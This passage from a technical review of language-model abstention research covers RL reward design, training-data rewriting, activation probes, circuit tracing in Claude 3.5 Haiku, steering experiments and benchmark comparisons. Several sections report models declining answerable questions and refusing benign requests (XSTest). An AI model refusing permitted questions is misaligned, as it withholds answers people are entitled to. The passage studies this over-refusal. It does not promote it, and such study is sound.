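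The balance also changed with the task. When the forbidden topic combined two concepts, such as bodies of water in England, the fine-tuned models answered only 47.7 percent of the questions they should have answered. Their gap grew to 42.6 points, the largest of any method, compared with 10 points for steering.

### Rewarding only correct answers

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Developers use this method to improve reasoning in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

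If only correct answers earn a reward, abstaining never scores better than guessing. Kalai and colleagues identified the same incentive in benchmark scoring. Every rewarded answer makes answering more likely, and no reward makes abstaining more likely. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested how much this affects abstention.

The experiment used four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on about 40,000 competition problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The trained models were then tested on three sets of unanswerable questions: word problems from the UMWP collection, 246 altered competition problems, and the unanswerable part of SelfAware.

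Abstention recall fell for all four models on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30 percent of the UMWP problems before training and 8 percent afterwards. Most other rates were close to zero after training. The instruction to admit ignorance was still in the prompt, but it had almost no effect once training had favoured answers.

### Adding unanswerable problems

Shi and colleagues then added unanswerable problems to the training set. They made these by having another language model, o3-mini, alter solvable problems, for example by removing a condition, making one vague or adding a contradiction. They checked 300 altered problems by hand and found that about 87 percent of the changes were correct, so roughly one in eight of the training problems labeled unanswerable may have been mislabeled.

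One altered problem shows why this task needs reasoning. Someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers that average 35 7/17. The solver must find the erased number. In the original problem, the numbers start at 1 and the answer is 7. Without that condition, other answers are possible, such as 37 if the numbers run from 27 to 44. A model trained only to be correct answered 37, based on the assumption that there were 18 numbers. A model trained with unanswerable problems found that several sets of numbers would fit and declined to answer.

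The model earned 1 point for declining to answer an unanswerable problem and 0 for giving any answer. On an answerable problem, it earned 1 point for the right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for declining. The table compares training on answerable problems alone with training in which a tenth of the problems were unanswerable. The last column shows average accuracy over five sets of answerable mathematics problems.

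| Model | Recall, UMWP | Recall, SelfAware | Recall, altered problems | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 34% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49% → 47% |

For three of the four models, recall rose greatly while accuracy fell by two to four points. The largest losses were on a set of 40 competition problems, where accuracy fell by up to 10 points. Shi and colleagues describe the training as restoring the ability to refuse, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up declining far more UMWP problems than it had originally, 85 percent compared with 30 percent before any of this training.

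### Whether discrimination improved

Shi and colleagues did not report how often the models declined answerable problems, but accuracy on easy problems gives a useful upper limit. After the mixed training, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 88 percent of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, so its over-abstention rate was at most 12 percent. Combined with a recall of 81 percent on UMWP, this gives a d′ of at least 2.05, provided the two sets contain similar problems. The trained model therefore distinguished answerable from unanswerable word problems fairly well.

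Most of the rise in recall could come from a change in the criterion, so the rise doesn't show that the unanswerable examples taught the model to discriminate. The model trained only on solvable problems could have had the same d′ of 2.05 and an extremely high criterion. With a recall of 1 percent, it would then have declined almost no answerable problems.

The result on SelfAware is harder to interpret because Shi and colleagues tested only its unanswerable questions. They take the high recall as a sign that the models learned to assess their own uncertainty, because SelfAware contains no mathematics. But all the answerable problems in training were mathematical, so training never rewarded the models for answering factual questions. A habit of declining anything outside mathematics would also have produced recall of 94 or 99 percent.

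### The training mix as a threshold

The share of unanswerable problems in training also affects how readily a model should abstain. Let q be the probability, given everything the model has worked out, that a problem is unanswerable, and let s be its chance of solving the problem if it is solvable. Under Shi and colleagues' reward, declining earns q on average and answering earns (1 − q)s. Declining is therefore better when

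q/(1 − q) > s

By Bayes' rule, q/(1 − q) equals the odds that a random problem from the training mix is unanswerable, multiplied by the strength of the evidence that this one is. If unanswerable problems make up a share u of the mix, the strength of the evidence has to exceed s(1 − u)/u. The table gives this threshold for s = 0.5, along with two models' approximate average recall over the three unanswerable sets.

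| Share unanswerable | Evidence needed to decline | Recall, Qwen2.5-7B | Recall, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5 to 1 | Below 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 4.5 to 1 | 80% | 15% |
| 30% | 1.2 to 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.5 to 1 | 95% | 95% |

When half the training problems are unsolvable, a model's best policy is to decline a problem it has a 50 percent chance of solving, even if the evidence mildly suggests that the problem is solvable. The model also loses little by declining hard problems, since it would probably get them wrong. Changing the mix of solvable and unsolvable problems is therefore partly another way to set one threshold for every question.

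As the share of unanswerable problems rose from zero to 50 percent, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55 to 45 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36 to 25 percent for Llama, which fits this account. Two other models did better, gaining much recall while losing few correct answers. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50 and 53 percent at every share. The small mathematics model's recall rose from 15 to 90 percent as the share went from 10 to 30 percent, while its accuracy stayed near 49 percent.

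### Rewarding an explanation

*Abstain-R1* also requires the model to explain each refusal. One of its examples gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y, without defining y. A useful reply would decline to answer and point out that y is undefined. A general habit of declining would not be enough to produce that explanation.

Any reply in the correct format earns a reward of 1 point. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns another point, a wrong answer adds nothing, and "I don't know" loses a point. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns another 0.3, plus 0.7 if a second model judges that the explanation matches a reference.

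Training began with supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, roughly 30 percent of which were unanswerable. During reinforcement learning, the model generated a group of replies to each question, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. This made refusals less likely on answerable problems when other replies in the group were correct, and more likely on unanswerable problems.

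*Abstain-R1* reports both abstention rates on Abstain-Test, a set of about 2,900 questions that come mostly from the same sources as the supervised examples. The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from those rates.

| Version of the 3B model | Recall | Over-abstention | Accuracy on answerable | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% | −0.43 | 1.10 |
| Original, five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% | 0.97 | 0.25 |
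| Supervised stage only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 55.4% | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 12.5% | 53.3% | 1.54 | 0.38 |
| Both stages (Abstain-R1) | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% | 1.30 | 0.18 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% | 0.87 | 2.14 |

Training clearly improved the model's ability to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions here. Recall rose by almost 59 points while over-abstention rose by less than two, which shifting the threshold could not have achieved. However, the original model was an unusually poor starting point. It declined answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones, so its refusals probably depended on something other than answerability, such as topic or difficulty.

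Five examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, fixed most of this problem without training. They raised d′ about as much as the supervised stage did. In larger models, which already discriminated better, the same kind of prompt had little effect on d′, which went from 1.07 to 1.05 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and from 1.37 to 1.45 in the 32-billion-parameter version.

The full model also declined and correctly identified the problem on 55 percent of unanswerable questions, compared with less than 1 percent for the original model. This is evidence that many of its refusals came from finding a real defect in the question. But explaining a defect and telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones are partly separate skills. The version trained with reinforcement learning alone had the highest d′ in the table, yet it declined with a correct explanation on only 8.5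 percent of unanswerable questions.

On answerable questions, Abstain-R1 was 8.4 points more accurate than the original model. The paper presents this as preserving performance. But Abstain-R1 was 10.3 points less accurate than the version trained without unanswerable questions, because it declined about 20 percent of answerable questions, while that version declined almost none. If nothing else had changed, about half of those extra refusals would have replaced correct answers.

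Some of the improvement did not transfer to Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice benchmark not used in training. Recall there rose from 30.0 to 40.1 percent and over-abstention from 15.3 to 16.8 percent, which raised d′ only from 0.50 to 0.71. A model can therefore learn to tell answerable from unanswerable questions of familiar kinds but do this much less well on other kinds.

### The penalty for needless refusals

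*Abstain-R1* also tests what happens when "I don't know" on an answerable question costs less. The penalty should mainly affect the threshold. If λ is the penalty and k is the chance that the model's explanation is correct, declining is better than answering when

q/(1 − q) > (s + λ)/(0.3 + 0.7k)

With s = 0.5 and k = 0.8, the model should decline when q is above 0.37 with no penalty, above 0.54 with a penalty of 0.5, and above 0.64 with a penalty of 1. The penalty gives the model no more information about which questions are unanswerable, although it could still lead the model to look for that information.

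| Penalty | Recall | Over-abstention | Accuracy on answerable | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% | 1.28 | −0.29 |
| 0.5 | 63.9% | 22.8% | 57.1% | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% | 1.30 | 0.18 |

Compared with no penalty, the full penalty raised the criterion by almost half a unit but hardly changed d′. It was still useful because it recovered 11 points of accuracy on answerable questions. The middle setting had a slightly lower d′ than the other two, but differences of this size could come from chance variation between training runs.

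The reward in *Abstain-R1* also scores declining an answerable question below answering it wrongly, whereas the scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues propose place abstaining between a right and a wrong answer. A model that can tell a problem is solvable but can't work out the answer should therefore guess. In the reward used by Shi and colleagues, a refusal and a wrong answer to a solvable problem both score zero, so guessing is still at least as good as refusing. Both methods train models to recognize defective questions, but neither rewards them for abstaining when they can't solve a sound one.

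The *Abstain-R1* experiments included a version trained without reinforcement learning. It learned from step-by-step solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-V3, and its supervised training set was expanded to include the questions used for reinforcement learning. It reached a recall of 78.4 percent and an over-abstention rate of 24.1 percent, for a d′ of 1.49. It discriminated better than Abstain-R1, so reinforcement learning was not necessary for learning to discriminate on this test, but its accuracy on answerable questions was 10 points lower.

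### Changing a few training examples

Ordinary fine-tuning data also contains examples that affect abstention, even when nobody chose them for that purpose. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tests whether changing a few of these examples can control abstention. The experiments used four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

To find relevant examples, the study used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. Here the behaviour was abstaining on 300 questions, mostly with unknown answers or false premises. A high-scoring example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply gives no number because she is fictional. A low-scoring example asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the reply confidently describes them.

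The researchers took 2.5 percent of the training data from each end of the ranking. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their replies, and then retrained each model from the same starting point. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Replacing the replies with abstentions consistently raised recall, and replacing them with replies that encourage answering lowered it. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

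The update formula suggests one reason why rewriting replies has a different effect from reweighting or deleting examples. Suppose a model already abstains with probability 0.9 on a question whose supplied reply is an abstention. That example's push toward abstaining is 1 − 0.9, or 0.1, so doubling its weight raises the push only to 0.2, and deleting it removes only 0.1. If the model instead abstains with probability 0.1 on a question whose supplied reply is an answer, rewriting that reply as an abstention changes the push from −0.1 to 0.9.

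The study also examines whether rewriting makes models refuse more broadly. Recall rose most on unknown answers and false premises, the two categories used to choose the examples, and less on subjective and underspecified questions. All of these categories are unanswerable, so the gains do not show how the change affected answerable questions.

Precision gives a more direct check. In OLMo2-1B, the smallest model, rewriting the highest-scoring examples raised recall from 35.4 to 43.0 percent but lowered precision from 66.3 to 63.1 percent. For every 1,000 unanswerable questions in the test, the model abstained correctly about 75 more times and mistakenly about 71 more times. Rewriting random examples instead added about 31 correct abstentions and 16 mistaken ones.

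If the study's accuracy figure is the share of questions on which the model correctly chose whether to abstain, the over-abstention rate rose from about 14 to 20 percent with the chosen examples, and d′ fell from 0.69 to 0.66. These are estimates, since the published F1 doesn't follow exactly from the published recall and precision, which suggests that the figures are averages over several question sets. They still indicate that rewriting mainly moved this model's criterion. F1 rose from 0.449 to 0.499 because the model had been declining too few unanswerable questions.

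The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples to encourage refusal raised the score on one set of harmful requests from 0.792 to 0.880, but lowered the score on XSTest, which checks for exaggerated caution, from 0.516 to 0.252. The researchers attribute this drop to over-refusal. However, rewriting the highest-scoring examples to discourage refusal also lowered the XSTest score to 0.252, so the score probably measures something besides over-refusal.

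## What internal activations reveal about answerability

Models might decline the wrong questions for two reasons. A model may compute whether a question has an answer but make little use of the result in its reply. If so, a system could read this information from the activations and use it to decide when to abstain. Alternatively, the model may have only weak information about answerability, which would limit how selective any such system could be. Probes that seem to find more may be detecting something easier, such as the vocabulary of the question.

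Researchers need more than an accurate probe to show that a model uses information about answerability in its activations. The probe also has to be more accurate than a classifier given only the text, and researchers have to change the activations to test whether the reply depends on them.

### Early evidence of unused information

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) compared probes of models' activations with the models' replies. They used three models, all now old, with 11 to 30 billion parameters. The questions came with passages from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. For each model and dataset, they trained a logistic-regression probe on 800 questions, half of them unanswerable. The probe used the last-layer activation for the first token of the reply.

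They also tested two prompts, one that only asked for an answer and one that included a hint about what to reply if the question had no answer. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three models for identifying unanswerable questions. The last column shows the score for declining every question, calculated from the size of each test set.

| Dataset | Replies, no hint | Replies, with hint | Probe, no hint | Declining everything |
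|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3–46.3 | 85.4–92.3 | 82.8–90.4 | 66.7 |
| Natural Questions | 5.7–21.8 | 83.9–85.6 | 85.5–87.3 | 81.6 |
| MuSiQue | 6.8–17.1 | 54.1–74.7 | 75.5–78.3 | 57.4 |

Without the hint, the probes did far better than the replies. On Natural Questions, however, 69 percent of the test questions were unanswerable, so declining every question would have scored nearly as well. On the other two datasets, the probes clearly found information that the replies did not reflect.

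The hint closed most of this gap, and on SQuAD 2.0 the hinted replies scored slightly higher than the probes. A change of threshold could explain much of the improvement. The 11-billion-parameter model's score on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 37.3 to 91.5, and a signal-detection model with a fixed d′ of 2.75 can produce both scores. It scores 37.3 with a very high threshold, declining 23 percent of unanswerable questions and almost no answerable ones. It scores 91.5 with a threshold midway between the two bell curves. The hint also lowered the quality of answers to answerable questions by about 8 percent on average.

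Slobodkin and colleagues also examined candidate replies that the models generated but did not return. Beam search keeps several candidates during generation and returns the most probable one. With three candidates per question, the 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2 scored 50.1 on SQuAD 2.0 when only the top candidate counted and 65.4 when an abstention anywhere among the three counted, so an abstention was often the second or third candidate. A similar pattern appeared in the activations used for probing, where unanswerable questions that a model had wrongly answered tended to lie between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones it had declined. This is what one would expect if the model's evidence of unanswerability is graded and its threshold for abstaining is too high.

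To test whether the replies depended on this information, the researchers erased it from Flan-UL2 by altering the last-layer activation just enough that no linear classifier could separate the two kinds of question. The F1 score fell from 50.1 to 31.2, and recall, calculated from the published accuracies, fell from about 33 to 18 percent. Exact-match accuracy on answerable questions also fell from 87.1 to 82.0 percent, so the change harmed more than abstention.

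The erasure shows that the information affected the replies, but not where the model computed it. Activations in the last layer, immediately before the logits, already reflect which word the model is about to produce, so erasing the direction there may have removed a tendency to begin with "unanswerable" and left earlier evidence about the passage intact. Lavi and colleagues partly avoided this problem by finding their directions in the middle layers.

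### A large gap on SelfAware

A 2026 forum study of Llama 3.1 8B reports a more extreme mismatch between probe results and the model's replies. The study used all of SelfAware, with a probe trained at each of the model's 32 layers. By layer 15, the probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4 percent balanced accuracy. The model abstained on 252 of 1,032 unanswerable questions (24.4 percent) and 641 of 2,337 answerable ones (about 27 percent).

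These rates give a d′ of −0.09 and a criterion of 0.65, so the model's abstentions were unrelated to answerability as SelfAware defines it, even though a simple classifier could use the activations to separate answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly. Changing the threshold for such abstentions could not make them target unanswerable questions.

Yet many of the over-abstentions may have been sensible, since the same model got only 42 percent of the answerable questions right in Wagner's sample. A reply that discusses several views on a philosophical question may also count as an answer, even though it doesn't claim to settle the question. The rates therefore depend on what the model knows and how abstentions are counted, as well as on whether the questions are answerable.

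The judge is another reason for doubt. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, classified all the replies, and the authors checked 15 of its decisions by hand. They agreed with all 15, but a judge with an 18 percent error rate would still pass that check about one time in twenty. The study also covers only one model.

The study's other measurements suggest that the direction the probe found has little to do with the decision to abstain. The researchers projected each question's activation onto the difference between the two group averages, with negative values indicating unanswerability. Unanswerable questions that the model answered had an average projection of −1.82, compared with −1.47 for those it declined. If the model had used this direction to decide when to abstain, the questions it declined should have had the more negative average.

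A second probe, trained to predict correct abstentions, reached a balanced accuracy of only 74.1 percent. The authors interpret this as a sign that the model only weakly represents its choice to abstain. But if the probe had to separate correct abstentions from all other questions, labeling every unanswerable question a correct abstention would have scored 87.5 percent. The lower score may therefore be due more to how the researchers fitted the probe to a rare category than to a limit of the activations.

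### Correct answers, wrong answers and unanswerable questions

Wagner sorts questions into three groups: answerable questions the model got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions. This avoids part of the confusion between knowledge and answerability. The experiment used at most 300 SelfAware questions for each of five models.

Wagner compared the model's confidence in its output with its activation at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. The confidence measures were the average log-probability of the answer's words and the uncertainty about its first word. Wagner used logistic-regression classifiers for both confidence and activations, so that the activations wouldn't have an advantage merely from having a trained classifier. The table shows the range of AUROC across the five models.

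| Source of information | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Activations | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Output confidence predicted fairly well whether an answer was correct, but poorly whether the question had an answer. Activations also predicted correctness, weakly in the two smallest models and well in the three larger ones. The tests were small and the intervals were wide. For the 14-billion-parameter model, for example, predicting answerability from confidence gave an AUROC of 0.54, with a 95 percent interval from 0.46 to 0.64.

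The averages for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, show how the three groups compare. Each signal is standardized, and higher values mean more confident or more answerable.

| Signal | Right answer | Wrong answer | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability, read from activations | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Wrong answers and unanswerable questions have almost the same output confidence, far below that of right answers. The answerability signal is almost the same for right and wrong answers but far lower for unanswerable questions.

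The training labels could have produced the second pattern, since they put right and wrong answers in the same class. Wagner therefore retrained the probe without the wrongly answered questions, so that it learned only to separate correctly answered questions from unanswerable ones. When tested on the wrongly answered questions, it still separated them from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98. The activations for questions a model gets wrong are thus closer to those for questions it gets right than to those for unanswerable questions.

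### Why confidence misses unanswerable questions

The probability of an answer depends on how much more likely the model rates that wording than the alternatives. The model gives most of the probability to a single answer when it has learned the fact well, and spreads it over answers that would fit the question when it lacks the fact.

Confidence measures how a model spreads probability across candidate answers, so it can be the same whether the model doesn't know the answer or no answer exists. Suppose a model is asked for the birth year of an obscure footballer and gives a probability of 0.2 to each of five years. If asked for the name of a treaty that was never named, it might also give 0.2 to each of five plausible names. Its confidence is 0.2 in both cases, although only the first question has an answer.

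A confidence threshold therefore can't distinguish the two questions. When a question has a false premise, for example that power plants store current, the model may not even be uncertain, because a false explanation can be as fluent as a true one.

Confidence does indicate answerability on some questions. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B ordinary factual questions about real and invented countries, output confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90. The model seems to have no favoured answer when a name is unfamiliar. Confidence is therefore unreliable mostly on questions that the model answers fluently.

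Model outputs can also contain more information about answerability when a prompt asks for it directly. When asked whether they could correctly answer each SelfAware question, Gemma and Llama assigned probabilities to "yes" that separated answerable from unanswerable questions with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.81. The three Qwen models reached only 0.59 to 0.66. Some of the information in the activations can therefore reach the output, but how much depends on the model.

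### What remains after controlling for vocabulary

An AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 is weaker evidence than it appears that the information about answerability is unused, because the classifier that saw only the questions' words reached 0.87 on SelfAware. The forum study's 97.4 percent comes from the same dataset and has the same weakness.

CREPE is a harder test because its sound and unsound questions come from the same Reddit forum. Wagner used 500 of each per model. The table compares AUROC on the two datasets.

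| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Output confidence, with a trained classifier | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking if the model can answer | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking if the premise is false | Not tested | 0.43–0.67 |
| Probe on activations | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference of averages on activations | Not tested | 0.74–0.78 |

These results partly support both explanations. The activations still outperform the vocabulary classifier and every signal from the output, so the models have information that their replies don't show. But that information is much weaker than the SelfAware results suggested. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.98 lets a system decline 80 percent of unanswerable questions and only 2 percent of answerable ones. With an AUROC of 0.76, declining 80 percent of the questions with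 false premises means also declining about 44 percent of those without.

Part of the drop may come from the task itself. Detecting a false premise requires knowing the fact that contradicts it, while no such fact is needed to recognize that a question about the meaning of life is unanswerable. The CREPE labels are also somewhat ambiguous, which limits how well any classifier can score.

The difference of averages did better on CREPE than the trained probe, possibly because logistic regression fits thousands of weights to a few hundred questions and so picks up accidental patterns. The probe's lower score may therefore not be the most one can read from the activations, and a non-linear classifier might find more.

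A probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, nearly as well as a probe trained on CREPE itself, although the two datasets differ in vocabulary and in the kinds of defects their questions have. On the invented countries, the SelfAware probe reached 0.76 for Gemma, and a probe trained on the countries reached 0.64 on SelfAware. These results suggest that the probes detect a common component that doesn't depend on particular words but is only moderately strong.

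A further test kept the form of the questions fixed and changed only the entity. It asked about the capitals, official languages and currencies of well-known countries and of real countries the model was unlikely to know reliably, such as Nauru. Internal signals separated known from unknown items with AUROCs of 0.93 to 1.00 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.80 to 0.87 in Qwen2.5-3B, while AUROCs for output uncertainty were between 0.42 and 0.55. In Gemma, the internal signal still reached 0.96 on a subset of 30 groups in which a country's prominence no longer predicted its label. These questions all have answers, so the test concerns gaps in the model's knowledge. The evidence for unused information is stronger for these gaps than on CREPE.

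### A default refusal that familiar names suppress

Probes show what a classifier can read from activations, but not how the model comes to abstain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model by Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, units that often respond to a recognizable concept, and identified which features strengthened or weakened others. They tested the resulting hypotheses by changing the original model's activations.

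When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this reply. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activated this group, so declining seemed to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activated the group further.

The same question about Michael Jordan activated features for known entities and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Claude replied "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport. Suppressing those features during the question about Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of an answer.

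In log-odds, the default acts like a constant in favour of abstaining, and familiarity subtracts an amount that varies with the question. Uniformly strengthening the "can't answer" features would raise that constant for questions about both Batkin and Jordan. Suppression by known-entity features is the part that can make abstention selective.

This suppression depends on recognizing a name rather than knowing the requested fact. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. Several known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Claude declined without any intervention.

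The Karpathy error does not fit either explanation well. The model did use an internal signal, but the signal measured familiarity with the person, and the question required knowledge of his papers. Making the reply depend more strongly on that signal would not fix the error and could make it more likely.

Gemma 2 2B, a smaller open model, has similar features. According to the forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, Ferrando and colleagues, working only with English text, found features in the model for known and unknown entities and showed by intervention that these features affect its behavior. The post extends the analysis to Arabic, where the model sometimes confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering still worked in such cases, which is more evidence that recognizing an entity is separate from having the right fact about it.

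Lindsey and colleagues think they found only part of the mechanism in Claude. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes, so the circuit may work differently on most questions.

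### A model whose default is to answer

Not every model declines by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tested Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 784 factual questions, some about events after the models' training data ended. Each model answered 30 to 32 percent correctly. But of the questions about later events that they didn't answer correctly, Llama declined 97.5 percent, Qwen about a third, and Gemma a share in between.

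Qwen refused 147 questions, all about later events. It gave wrong answers to 156 questions about earlier events instead of refusing them. It therefore seems to attempt an answer by default and to refuse only when it detects cues such as a recent year in the question. A search through 32,768 learned features found several that predicted a refusal but none that predicted a false answer.

The study compared its probes with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, topic and length. At predicting whether Qwen would decline or give a wrong answer, the probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers. The margin was 16.3 points for Gemma and a negligible 2.2 for Llama. However, these probes predict what the model will do, and the activations just before a reply must contain some trace of that. Those activations don't necessarily contain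 equally good information about what the model should do.

The probe's margin in predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct was only about 2 points, within the noise. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the margin was 4 points for Qwen and 25 for Llama. The probe gained only about 6 points on a larger Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference. The paper suggests training as a possible cause, since Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had confidently answered wrongly. Models of similar accuracy may therefore vary widely in how much usable information their activations contain.

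An intervention on Qwen also showed that a refusal direction may control little beyond the opening words of a reply. The experiment added the direction once, in the last layer, just before the first word of the reply. When the added vector was about as long as the activation, 97 percent of replies to questions that the model had previously answered wrongly began with words typical of a refusal. But only 30 percent were refusals, because most replies went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words produced about the same refusal rate.

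The same push turned about 13 percent of the correctly answered questions into refusals and another 30 percent into wrong answers. With only 30 questions in each group, we can't tell whether the difference between 30 and 13 percent reflects any selectivity. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into false answers and left nearly all correct answers intact. The direction mainly controlled how the reply began, and the model's knowledge of the fact then affected how it continued.

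### Models that do use their confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* shows that models do not entirely ignore their internal signals, despite the mismatch between probes and replies. In its experiments, models first had to choose among four answers to factual questions while their confidence was recorded. They then saw the same questions with a fifth option, abstaining, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer among the options. Every question did have one, so each abstention here was an over-abstention.

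GPT-4o abstained, by choosing the fifth option, on 56.6 percent of 1,000 questions. Its earlier confidence predicted whether it abstained about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, the question's wording, or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77 percent confidence. The other models analysed, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, showed the same general relation between confidence and abstention.

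But GPT-4o applied the threshold loosely. According to the fitted curve, it would still abstain about 27 percent of the time at 97 percent confidence. Its accuracy rose only from 63.7 percent on all questions to 69.1 percent on those it answered. On separate questions, its confidence had distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If that held here, using a strict confidence cut-off to select the same number of questions to answer would have given an accuracy of roughly 94 percent, assuming that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers. Some of the shortfall arises because GPT-4o's preferred answer changed on about 18 percent of questions once it could abstain.

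The causal test used Gemma 3 27B. The researchers subtracted the average activation for low-confidence answers from the average for high-confidence ones, using 25 correctly answered questions in each group. They then added the resulting vector, or its reverse, to the model's activations as it responded to 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2 percent of these questions without steering, 66.5 percent with the strongest steering toward low confidence, and 7.0 percent with the strongest steering toward high confidence.

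Accuracy on the answered questions changed much less, from 59.2 percent with low-confidence steering to 53.7 percent with high-confidence steering. If the model gave the same answers whenever it answered under both settings, about 51 percent of the additional answers were right, so the questions it declined under low-confidence steering were only slightly harder for it than the ones it still answered. Confidence affected whether Gemma abstained, but raising or lowering it for every question mostly changed how often Gemma abstained, as expected from a uniform intervention.

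The researchers estimate that 67 percent of the steering effect came from a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26 percent from a change in how the model used its confidence. The 67 percent figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The measure of shifted confidence includes the probability of the abstention option, and Gemma abstains when that option is the most probable, so the measure is close to the outcome it is supposed to explain. The steering vector has a similar problem. The researchers ranked questions by confidence in the best answer minus confidence in abstaining, so the vector may partly represent a preference for the fifth option, abstention.

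Even so, the experiment limits the claim that models leave information unused. Whether these models abstained depended on their confidence in a particular answer, and Wagner found that this kind of confidence is a poor indicator of whether a question has an answer at all. A model can therefore act on its confidence fairly consistently and still give a fluent answer to a question with a false premise instead of declining it.

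In Gemma 3 27B, the activations held little information beyond the model's output confidence, even about correctness. A probe on the activations just before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for output confidence. Making Gemma follow its internal signals more closely would therefore have done little to improve its choice of which of these multiple-choice questions to decline.

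## Comparisons of released models

Each new release of a language model combines many changes in data, size and training. Comparing releases can show whether ordinary development has made models more selective or has only changed how readily they decline. Recall alone isn't enough to tell which has happened, so two studies from 2026 estimate discrimination and the criterion separately for each model.

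### Recall on twenty datasets

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. It sorted the unanswerable questions into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. A question with missing context might ask how much of a drug to give a dog, stating the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. For three datasets of mathematics and science problems, it included each original problem and a copy with everything before the final question removed.

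A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time. Errors at that rate make models look less selective than they are. If the judge mislabeled abstentions and answers equally often, a model with a recall of 90 percent and an over-abstention rate of 5 percent would appear to have a recall of about 80 percent and an over-abstention rate of about 16 percent.

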